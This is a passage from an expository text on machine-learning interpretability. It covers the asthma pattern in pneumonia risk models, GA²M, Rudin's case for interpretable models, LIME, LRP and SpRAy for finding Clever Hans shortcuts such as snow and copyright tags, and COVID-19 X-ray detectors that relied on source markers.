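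The researchers could have checked the network for the asthma pattern without reading its internal values, by changing "asthma" from no to yes in each test record, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. With only 46 facts per patient, they could have done this for every fact. The same test might well have found a pregnancy effect too, if the records had included pregnancy. It works less well for patterns that depend on several facts at once, because the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to check.

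### A model made of separate terms

Caruana and his co-authors returned to the problem with a more flexible kind of readable model. A generalized additive model gives each fact about the patient its own score and adds up the scores. Their version, called GA²M, also has scores for some pairs of facts. If p is the predicted probability of death, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

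The left side is the logarithm of the odds of death. On the right, β₀ is a baseline shared by all patients, xⱼ is one fact about the patient, such as age, and fⱼ is a function that turns that fact into a score. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. In logistic regression without pair terms, every fⱼ is a straight line, but here the training procedure learns it from the data and it can take almost any shape.

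The procedure first fits the functions for single facts and then looks for pairs of facts that explain some of the remaining error. The pneumonia model uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which makes 56 terms in all. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so a positive score means the patient's risk is above average in that respect.

People read the model through a graph of each term. On the graph for age, the score stays at about −0.27 up to age 50, reaches zero at about 70 and rises to about +0.35 at 86. Scores are added to the log odds, so being 86 multiplies the odds of death by e^0.35, or about 1.4, compared with the baseline. Terms for pairs of facts are shown as coloured maps, with one fact on each axis and the colour showing the score. On the map for age and cancer, risk is highest for the youngest adults with cancer.

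The asthma graph showed a lower risk for patients with asthma, as the older models had found. Other graphs showed lower risks for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same explanation as for asthma, that these patients may get earlier or more intensive treatment, but they had not confirmed it. These two patterns are perhaps better evidence for the value of readable models than the asthma pattern, because nobody was looking for them.

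The heart-rate graph exposed a problem with the data. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the researchers found that no patient had a recorded value in that range. The database recorded both normal and missing heart rates as zero.

The graphs show exactly how the model calculates risk but not what causes that risk in patients, so they can also mislead. For example, the age graph jumps at 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change in health insurance, and the second might be an accident of the training.

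### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a hospital admits anyone whose predicted risk of death is 5% or more. A 35-year-old with asthma arrives with pneumonia and is breathing fast. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 |
| Age 35 | −0.3 |
| Breathing rate of 32 per minute | +0.4 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.1 |
| All other terms except asthma | −0.5 |
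| Asthma | −0.7 |
| Total | −3.2 |

The total of −3.2 corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^3.2), or about 3.9%, so the hospital would send the patient home. Without the asthma term, the total would be −2.5 and the probability about 7.6%, so the hospital would admit the patient. Anyone looking at the list of scores can see that the asthma term alone changes the decision.

A doctor who objects to the term can have it set to zero, which gives a predicted risk of 7.6%, or replaced with a positive score. For example, +0.5 would give a total of −2.0, or a risk of about 11.9%. Because every term averages zero, removing one doesn't bias the model's predictions overall.

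A doctor who corrects the asthma score has to estimate the right value from medical knowledge, because the records don't show what happens to asthma patients at home. Wheezing is a separate term in the pneumonia model, so if engineers deleted the asthma column and retrained the model, the wheezing term might take over some of asthma's effect. It is safer to edit the finished model and then check the related terms.

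### How the readable model scored

Caruana and colleagues compared GA²M with logistic regression and with random forests and LogitBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees into models people can't easily read. They also tested all the methods on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The scores are AUCs.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
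|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA²M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

GA²M had the best score on pneumonia and nearly tied with LogitBoost on the other task. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the paper says the 1990s network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, which would put it at roughly 0.86. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 conference abstract, states that the readable model was as accurate as the best of those old networks.

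The result is encouraging, but the differences are small and some of the people who ran the comparison had invented GA²M. The model for the second task is also hard to call readable, because it had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to review in full. The researchers presented only the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. This helps a doctor understand one prediction but is less useful for finding a dangerous rule that might affect other patients.

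The rule-based system of the 1990s had a similar weakness. In the 1997 comparison it used between 90 and 427 rules, depending on how cautious the researchers wanted it to be. A person can read 200 rules one at a time and notice an odd one, but working out what they do together is harder.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions from the start, instead of building an unreadable model and explaining it afterwards. She objects mainly that post hoc explanations can't be completely faithful to the original model. If one were, people could use it and throw the original away. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user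 doesn't know which ones. Even an explanation that predicts the model's outputs correctly can rely on different facts than the model does.

This argument is strongest for a judge or doctor who has to act on a single explanation. But a developer who saw in a rough explanation of the pneumonia network that asthma lowered the predicted risk could have confirmed it by changing the asthma entry in a few records.

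Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. She limits the claim mostly to tables of data in which each column has a clear meaning, such as age or number of previous arrests. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information. A list of three if-then rules that uses only age, sex and previous offences has error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

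In Rudin's experience, readable models can eventually lead to better accuracy. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on any fixed version of the data. The large improvements came when the team interpreted the results, then found and corrected mistakes in the data. The heart-rate graph in the pneumonia model revealed the same sort of data mistake.

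The pneumonia studies mostly support her on accuracy. Cooper and colleagues estimated that showing that any of the other models differed from logistic regression would have taken at least 27,000 test cases, and about 450,000 on average. Research of this kind also gave doctors a readable tool. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) used data on 14,199 inpatients to derive a rule that sorts patients into five classes based on 20 facts about each patient. The rule also predicted deaths well among the 2,287 patients in the second dataset.

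Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid an unreadable model if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces an unreadable model to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. Both proposals depend on how people measure performance. In the pneumonia case, an unreadable model that kept the asthma pattern might score slightly higher on past records than an interpretable model that a doctor had corrected. A regulator who compared only those scores could allow the more dangerous model.

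### Images and text

Additive models are readable because their inputs mean something to people. A doctor knows what a breathing rate of 32 implies, but the brightness of one pixel in an X-ray means nothing without the pixels around it. A small image of 200 by 200 has 40,000 pixels and about 800 million pairs of pixels, so graphing every term would be useless even if a model of this form worked well. Text has a similar problem, because a word's meaning depends on the words around it.

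Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved accuracy on images, and that interpretability is much harder to define there. She argues that developers can still build some forms of interpretability into an image model without losing accuracy, for example by making the model compare a new case with earlier ones. A doctor could check those comparisons, but if a neural network judges which cases are similar, that judgement may be no easier to understand than a direct prediction. For general writing or translation, nobody has produced an interpretable model that performs as well as large neural networks, so developers of these systems have to rely on testing and imperfect explanations.

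### Whether tested reliability is enough

The philosophers Alex John London (2019) and Maya Krishnan (2020) argue that well-tested reliability can justify using a system that nobody can explain. Medicine already accepts this for some drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain. If people insist on an explanation, they may reject a system that would have saved more lives.

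In the 2005 study, the neural network would have admitted 18 of the test patients whom doctors had treated at home. Three of those 18 (16.7%) had a dire outcome, compared with 1.8% of all the patients treated at home. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the network could spot some patients whose danger doctors had missed, and that rejecting it might have meant losing this benefit.

Caruana (2017) takes the opposite view in his slides. He imagines a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on data from a million patients, and insists that a human expert must be able to understand and edit it before anyone uses it on patients.

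How well the argument from reliability applies to the pneumonia network depends on what counts as a test. The network would have passed a test on past records, even with the asthma fault. But regulators don't approve drugs on this kind of evidence alone. They expect trials that compare outcomes for patients who take the drug and patients who don't. The equivalent here would be a trial of the decisions doctors make with the model's help. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues outlined a trial in which randomly chosen doctors would see the model's predictions and others would not. They thought high accuracy was probably necessary for a useful model but not sufficient.

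Such trials are feasible. Cooper and colleagues cite a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients in which giving doctors a model's mortality predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

A trial could still have missed the asthma fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each half of a trial has 1,000 patients, including 80 with asthma, and that 5% of patients would normally die. In the half where doctors use the model, they send home 40 asthma patients they would otherwise have admitted, which raises those patients' risk of death from 5% to 15% and causes four more deaths. With about 50 deaths expected in each half, chance alone could produce a difference of 10, so comparing total deaths would probably not expose the fault. Even if the researchers counted asthma patients separately, they would be comparing about eight deaths with four, which is too few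 to be conclusive. The model might also save enough other patients to make the overall result look good.

Doctors in the trial might protect some of these patients by ignoring the model's advice to send them home. But this would also hide the fault, which could then do more harm in a hospital where staff trusted the model more.

If a trial did detect the fault, it would be because asthma patients had died. Drug trials carry the same kind of risk, so researchers look for signs of harm in the laboratory before they give a new drug to people. Reading a model's terms, or changing its inputs one at a time, can serve the same purpose with very little effort. Showing that the model helps patients still takes a trial, but in the pneumonia project this kind of check was enough to find the asthma rule before any patient depended on it.

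## Image classifiers that relied on snow and a copyright tag

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Hans appeared to do arithmetic. His owner, a mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, asked him questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. A commission of 13 people looked for tricks in 1904 and found none. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans needed to see the questioner. He got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see them and 2 of 35 when he couldn't. He also failed if the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans stopped tapping when he saw the questioner relax, after tensing as the taps approached the right number.

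Researchers now use the name Clever Hans for a model that relies on a shortcut, meaning a cue that happens to accompany the right answer. In the readable pneumonia model, the cue appeared as a term for asthma that anyone could look up. An image classifier has no such list of terms, so researchers need another way to find the cue. In two experiments, they used explanation methods to do this, first with a cue they had planted and then with one that nobody had noticed.

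### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately built a bad classifier. They picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a logistic regression on features from an early layer of one of Google's image networks. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. The animal's colour, position and pose made no difference.

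The researchers wanted to know whether people would notice the flaw with the help of LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), an attribution method that they introduced in the same paper. LIME explains one prediction at a time. It doesn't need access to the inside of the model, only the ability to run it on new inputs. For a picture, it works in five steps:

1. Divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
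2. Make many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output, such as the probability of "wolf".
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a small linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from which patches are visible.

The explanation consists of the patches with the largest weights in the linear model. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

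L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here x is the original picture, f is the classifier and z is an altered copy. The list z′ has a 1 for each patch visible in the copy and a 0 for each hidden one. The sum measures how far the simple model's outputs are from the classifier's. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between copy and original grows, and σ sets how fast it shrinks. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity. For pictures, it rules out any g that uses more than a fixed number of patches, such as 10.

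Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture has only two patches, the animal and the snow.

| Animal | Snow | Classifier's probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.90 |
| Hidden | Visible | 0.85 |
| Visible | Hidden | 0.20 |
| Hidden | Hidden | 0.15 |

A linear model with a constant of 0.15 and weights of 0.05 for the animal and 0.70 for the snow fits all four rows exactly, so LIME would highlight the snow.

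The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten pictures with the classifier's answers, eight of which were right. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow that it called a husky and a husky in snow that it called a wolf. Of the 27 students, 10 said they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations. Afterwards, only 3 trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow.

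The explanations probably caused much of this change, but the experiment can't show how much. No comparison group answered the questions twice without seeing explanations, and being asked again may have made some students suspicious. The classifier's two mistakes were also a strong hint, since they were on the only two pictures in which the background didn't match the animal. The experiment is evidence that people can recognise a simple flaw from an explanation, but because the researchers had arranged the flaw, it doesn't show that flaws like this occur in practice.

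### The classifier that scored higher and worked worse

Ribeiro and colleagues also studied a flaw they had not introduced on purpose. They trained a classifier to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of messages from old internet discussion groups. It classified 94.0% of the held-out messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

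The researchers then removed many of these misleading words by hand and trained a second classifier, which scored 88.6% on the held-out data. To test both classifiers outside the original dataset, they collected 819 web pages on each subject. The original classifier had the higher held-out score, but it was right on only 57.3% of the web pages, not much better than guessing, while the second was right on 69.0%.

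People recruited online, with no training in machine learning, could mostly pick the better classifier after seeing explanations of a few messages. In another test, similar recruits deleted words that seemed irrelevant to religion, and the retrained classifiers did better on the web pages, which the recruits had never seen. Each round of deletions took a person 3.6 minutes on average. This is better evidence for explanations than the wolf experiment, because the researchers could check the recruits' choices against new data. But the task suited the method, because a header word in a list is obviously out of place and easy to delete.

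The recruits did better when a program chose which messages they saw, picking ones whose explanations together covered as many of the important words as possible. Ribeiro and colleagues had no version of this for pictures, because a patch in one photograph has no exact counterpart in the next, whereas a word like "Posting" is the same in every message.

### The tag on the horse photographs

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. It covers 20 categories, including horses, boats and sheep. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) used it to compare a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind. A Fisher vector classifier measures small regions all over the picture, summarises the measurements as one long list of numbers and takes a weighted sum of them. The scores below are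 average precision, which is high if a classifier ranks the pictures that contain an object above those that don't.

| Category | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network | What the Fisher vector classifier mostly used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | A copyright tag, in the pictures that had one |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | Water |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | Wool texture, with some help from grass |
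| Mean of all 20 | 59.99% | 72.12% | |

The two classifiers did almost equally well on horses. For one horse picture, however, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was brightest in the bottom left corner. (A heatmap uses colour to show how much each part of a picture contributed to the output.) The researchers looked closely at that corner and found a small copyright tag.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), a later paper from largely the same group, followed this up. About a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and the test data had such a tag, and these pictures came from one online collection of horse photographs. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in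 a meadow, the classifier labelled it a horse. Erasing the tag hardly changed the deep network's output.

These interventions make the case convincing. Pfungst removed the horse's cue, but critics have pointed out that he never reliably produced wrong answers by giving the cue at the wrong moment. Lapuschkin and colleagues changed the classifier's answers both by removing the tag and by adding it to pictures without horses. They present these edits on individual pictures, but they also compared tagged and untagged horse pictures across the test set, and the Fisher vector classifier found considerably more of the tagged ones.

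The tag can account for only part of the 80.45%, since four-fifths of the horse pictures didn't have it. Many of the untagged pictures came from riding competitions, and the classifier often relied on the hurdles in them. It had a similar weakness with boats. It treated a picture of a shipwreck on land as strong evidence against "boat" and classified it as "aeroplane".

According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models tend to learn a shortcut when it is less noisy than the features people wanted them to use. A printed tag is less noisy than a horse because it looks nearly the same in every picture, while horses differ in colour, pose and distance from the camera.

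Lapuschkin and colleagues think the deep network avoided the tag because it had already learned from ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection with categories for zebras and sorrel horses. That may be right, but the two classifiers also differed in other ways. The network learned the 20 categories from the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC instead of the 2007 edition. It also worked on squares of 227 by 227 pixels, while the Fisher vector classifier used pictures up to 480 pixels long. A small printed tag may have been hard to make out at the lower resolution.

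### How relevance propagation makes a heatmap

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Unlike LIME, LRP needs access to the model's internal values. It takes an output score, such as the score for "horse", and passes it back through the model one layer at a time until every pixel has a share, called its relevance. In the basic method, these shares add up to the original score.

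The basic rule for passing relevance back from one layer to the layer before it is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ

Here j is a unit in the later layer, i is one of its inputs, and zᵢⱼ is i's contribution to j, usually the input's value times its weight. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If an input feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of what it receives from each.

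Suppose a unit has a relevance of 4 and two inputs. One input has the value 2 and a weight of 3, so it contributes 6. The other has the value 1 and a weight of 2, so it contributes 2. The total is 8. The first input gets 6/8 of the relevance, which is 3, and the second gets 2/8, which is 1.

The rule produces extreme relevances when contributions nearly cancel. If they are 6 and −5.9, the total is only 0.1, and the two inputs get relevances of 240 and −236. One remedy is to add a small constant, ε, to the size of the total. With ε = 1, the relevances are about 21.8 and −21.5, but they add up to about 0.4 instead of 4, so most of the relevance is lost. Bach and colleagues nevertheless found that this version gave the best heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier. They judged a heatmap by scrambling the picture's regions in order of relevance and measuring how quickly the classifier's score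 fell.

LIME estimates how the output changes when parts of a picture are hidden, while LRP divides the output for the unaltered picture among its pixels. LRP's designers chose the rule for dividing it, and other rules produce different heatmaps. Researchers have since tested whether either kind of heatmap is reliable, with mixed results.

### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

To find the tag, a person had to examine individual heatmaps and wonder about a bright corner. Nobody can do this for a large collection, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups the heatmaps for a category so that a person can look at a few from each group.

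SpRAy first shrinks every heatmap to the same small size, such as 20 by 20, and links each one to the heatmaps most similar to it. It then looks for groups of heatmaps that have many links within the group and few to the rest. To find them, it records the links in a table W, in which an entry is 1 if two heatmaps are linked and 0 if not, and computes L = D − W, where D lists how many links each heatmap has. The eigenvalues of L, numbers that summarise its structure, reveal the groups, because the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups.

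Four heatmaps that form two linked pairs, for example, give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. The two zeros correspond to the two pairs. In real data there are usually a few links between groups, so some of the zeros become small positive numbers. The researchers then look for a sudden jump from small eigenvalues to larger ones. (In practice they use a rescaled version of L, so that they can compare categories of different sizes.)

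SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps. In one, the classifier used the horse and rider, and in another it used the hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two groups were pictures with the copyright tag, upright in one group and wide in the other. The researchers ranked the 20 categories by how clearly their heatmaps separated into groups, and "horse" came first. The same analysis of the photographs themselves didn't separate the tagged ones, because a small tag hardly affects how similar two photographs are.

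SpRAy also found a fault in the deep network. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating their border pixels. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye without noticing this. Finding it is perhaps more impressive than finding the tag, because they already knew about the tag when they developed SpRAy.

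Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended the method to ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. They scored each category by how clearly its heatmaps fell into separate groups, and looked at the highest-scoring categories first. Among other things, they found a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, two different watermarks on pictures of cartons, and a grey border on pictures of mountain bikes. For "stole", a kind of shawl, the network relied on the heads of the mannequins wearing the stoles.

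To check the ranking, the researchers examined the 20 categories with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. A high score was a good sign that a category had a suspicious cue, but they found a few such cues even among the lowest-scoring categories. The most distinct groups of pictures within a category aren't always the faulty ones. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct groups were ordinary, and the third contained bare male torsos, which often appear with swimming trunks but shouldn't identify them. A person still has to decide which cues are legitimate, and Anders and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements were subjective.

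Methods that look for unusual pictures without using explanations can miss these cues. Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in another collection and trained a network on them. They then tried to find the altered pictures by looking for unusual internal states, but did no better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.5. The same method had an AUC of 1.0 when they put the patch on pictures of other things and relabelled those as aeroplanes, as someone sabotaging the network might do. They suggest that a relabelled picture stands out because only the patch points to "aeroplane", whereas a patched picture of a real aeroplane still looks like one.

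### Repairing a classifier

The simplest fix is to delete the affected pictures and retrain the model. For the horse classifier, this would mean losing a fifth of the horse pictures and all the useful information in them, and retraining a large network can be expensive.

Anders and colleagues propose two alternatives. Both begin with a probe that they train to tell pictures with the cue from pictures without it, using the internal states at one layer of the network. The probe supplies a direction v, along which the internal states change when the cue is present. Both repairs then apply the same formula to an internal state x:

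h(x) = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz

The formula replaces the part of x that lies in the direction v with the corresponding part of a reference state z, and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. In the projective repair, z is the average of pictures without the tag. The network then treats every picture as if it had no tag, and needs no further training. In the augmentative repair, z is the average of pictures with the tag. The researchers apply the formula at random to pictures from all categories while they continue to train the later layers. The tag then appears with sheep and cars as often as with horses, so it no longer helps to identify a horse.

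Projective repair assumes that nothing else the network needs lies along v, which Anders and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. Suppose an internal state consists of two numbers, the first for horse shape and the second for the tag. A tagged horse has the state (3, 5), and the average clean horse picture has (3, 1). If v points exactly along the tag dimension, the repair turns (3, 5) into (3, 1), as intended. But if the probe finds the direction (0.6, 0.8), perhaps because most of its tagged examples also showed horses, the repair produces about (1.1, 2.4). Much of the tag signal remains, and the network has lost most of the evidence of a horse.

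Anders and colleagues report that their repairs significantly reduced reliance on such cues. They demonstrate the approach on ImageNet, photographs of faces and images of skin lesions. In a simple two-category example, projective repair also moved the boundary between the categories towards one of them, but the researchers could correct this by choosing a different z.

Another approach is to penalise the network during training whenever its heatmap is bright in the wrong place. Anders and colleagues are sceptical of this because other researchers have shown that a network can be altered to produce almost any heatmap while its predictions stay the same. Training might therefore improve the heatmap without changing what the network relies on.

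Testing a repaired horse classifier on the original test pictures could be misleading, because they contain the tag too. A classifier that ignored the tag might well score lower than before, just as correcting the asthma rule would tend to lower the pneumonia model's score. A better test would be to add and remove the tag in new pictures and see whether the output changes. A classifier that passed might still rely on hurdles, because each repair addresses only a cue that somebody has already identified.

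### Models trained without labels

Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large model that developers train once on broad data, often without labels, and then adapt to many tasks. Such a model can learn to connect a copyright tag with horses even if nobody labels the pictures that show horses. For example, a model might learn by matching pictures from the internet with their captions. If a horse website puts its tag on every photograph, the model can learn that the tag predicts captions about horses.

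Jacob Kauffmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that Clever Hans errors are widespread in image models trained without labels. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also cites earlier evidence of these errors in anomaly detection, where a model learns what normal examples look like and flags anything unusual. According to the survey, large datasets collected automatically from the web are especially likely to contain accidental correlations.

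Pretraining on ImageNet may have protected the PASCAL VOC network from relying on the horse tag. But ImageNet also contains watermarks, and a network that learns to rely on them can pass that reliance on to every system developers build from it. The PASCAL VOC network's reliance on the blue strips beside aeroplanes appeared later, during the final stage of training on the new task. Developers who adapt a foundation model therefore have to check for cues learned in both stages, though they may not have access to the data from the first.

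### Where a model looked and what it used

A heatmap shows which part of a picture affected the output, but not which feature of that part the model used. For the wolf classifier, LIME highlighted the snow, and the researchers counted students as correct if they mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent. But the researchers describe the classifier as responding to snow or to a light background at the bottom of the picture. It may have been using brightness, in which case it would also have labelled a picture with pale sand "wolf". The highlighted patches would look much the same either way.

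Some cues are spread across the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels a photograph "retro" because of its brownish tint, like that of old prints. Hiding patches of the photograph can't reveal this, since the tint remains in the rest.

People may also infer too much from a heatmap. For pictures of sheep, the deep network's heatmaps were brightest along the animals' outlines, and Bach and colleagues concluded that it had learned the shape of a sheep. That is plausible, but the outline is also where pale wool meets green grass, and a network that used only this contrast might produce a similar heatmap. Researchers could test which explanation is right by showing the network a sheep-shaped patch of another colour, or a pale object of a different shape on grass.

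A heatmap is more useful for finding signs of a problem than for ruling one out. If it highlights a corner with a printed tag, something is probably wrong, and erasing the tag will show whether the classifier relies on it. If it highlights the horse, the classifier could be using the horse's shape, its colour, the saddle or the rider's legs. A developer who checked only the heatmap could approve a classifier that fails on a horse without a rider.

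## COVID-19 detectors that failed at other hospitals

Early in the pandemic, several research groups trained neural networks to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were public, so the groups gathered positive images from one set of sources and took negative images from older collections. Any consistent difference between the sources then also separated patients with COVID-19 from patients without it. In the data behind many early detectors, nearly every image carried a mark of its source, similar to the copyright tag on the horse photographs.

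In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built detectors in the same way to find out what the detectors learned. They concluded that most of the detectors' performance came from shortcuts.

### Where the X-rays came from

The researchers assembled two datasets. They designed the first to resemble the data used for the published detectors. Its 112,120 negative X-rays came from a single US hospital, the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection of figures in scientific papers and images on websites.

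The second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain, was meant to be fairer. One hospital supplied the 96,270 negative X-rays, and several hospitals in the region supplied the 1,596 positive ones. The same research team published both sets, but the X-rays were taken in different periods.

DeGrave and colleagues describe the first arrangement as close to worst-case confounding, because an image's source reveals the diagnosis. A model that could only tell whether an X-ray came from the NIH would make no mistakes on this dataset, including its held-out images.

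Accuracy would be a poor measure here too, since 99.6% of the X-rays in the first dataset are negative. The researchers instead used AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen COVID-19 patient than to a randomly chosen patient without the disease.

The networks had an AUC of about 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources as their training data, whichever dataset they were trained on. On images from the other dataset, the AUC was 0.76 for networks trained on one dataset and 0.70 for those trained on the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Networks trained on the Valencia data also failed on the other dataset, so taking all the images from one region had not solved the problem.

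A score can fall at a new hospital for other reasons, and the researchers tested some of them. Simpler models had the same gap. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They tested this because the diagnoses might have meant different things. X-rays in scientific papers probably show clear signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs.

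Other teams found similar failures. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* reports precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are right, of 0.94 to 1.00 on familiar data and 0.10 to 0.61 across datasets. *Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* describes a network that learned to tell COVID-19 X-rays from the NIH's normal ones. When the researchers tested it with normal X-rays from another collection, it still detected 96% of the COVID-19 cases but labelled almost every normal X-ray as COVID-19. It may have learned to recognise the NIH's images and label everything else as COVID-19. However, the other collection contains X-rays of young children, so the patients differed as well as the source.

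### What the attribution maps highlighted

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee first made attribution maps to find out which differences the networks used. Their method compares an X-ray with many reference images and scores each pixel by its share of the difference in the network's output.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where signs of COVID-19 appear. But they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters or tokens that label the patient's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the sources. Other highlighted areas included arrows drawn on images for publication, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use any of these to assess COVID-19.

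Some of these areas probably reflect how the patient was positioned. In a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front. If a patient is too ill to stand, staff often send the beam from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. A network could use such differences to recognise the source of an image, or to guess that the patient was seriously ill, without detecting COVID-19.

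### Turning a negative X-ray into a positive one

The other explanation method generated counterfactual images, which are real images altered so that a model puts them in a different category. Unlike an attribution map, a counterfactual image can show what matters about a region, such as its brightness or texture.

The researchers generated theirs with CycleGAN, a method that trains two networks to translate between two sets of images. One network, G, turns a negative X-ray x into a positive-looking one, and the other, F, turns a positive X-ray y into a negative-looking one. Two more networks try to tell the generated images from real ones, and G and F improve by fooling them. That alone would allow G to ignore x and produce any convincing positive X-ray, so the training also penalises the error after a round trip:

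L = E‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

Here ‖ ‖₁ adds the absolute differences in brightness over all pixels, and E averages over many images. Suppose x has three pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the round trip returns 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. The penalty for this image is 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. To keep the penalty low, G has to preserve most of the original X-ray, so a person can compare the two versions and see what changed.

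When G made an X-ray look positive, it made the lungs more opaque, as COVID-19 does. It also added or removed laterality markers and changed the brightness of the image's borders.

CycleGAN learned from the X-rays without access to the detectors, so its changes show differences that a detector could use but doesn't necessarily use. The researchers confirmed that their detectors' outputs changed reliably on the generated images, which means the detectors relied on at least some of what CycleGAN changed. Because it changed several things at once, this test can't show which of them mattered.

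### Swapping the markers

To separate the cues, the researchers manually swapped the laterality markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. A rise of 13.85 multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to turn a predicted probability of 0.1% into 99.9%.

For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the first score as much, and judging by their p-value, only four raised the second score as much. In another X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57. These effects were measured on individual X-rays, so their sizes may not be typical, but the edits show that the detectors responded to cues unrelated to the lungs.

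| Cue | Attribution maps | Generated images | Edited by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity of the lungs | Sometimes highlighted | Changed | No |
| Laterality markers | Often highlighted | Added or removed | Yes, large effect |
| Position of the shoulders | Often highlighted | Not singled out | Yes, large effect |
| Borders of the image | Highlighted | Changed | No |
| Diaphragm and heart outline | Highlighted | Not singled out | No |

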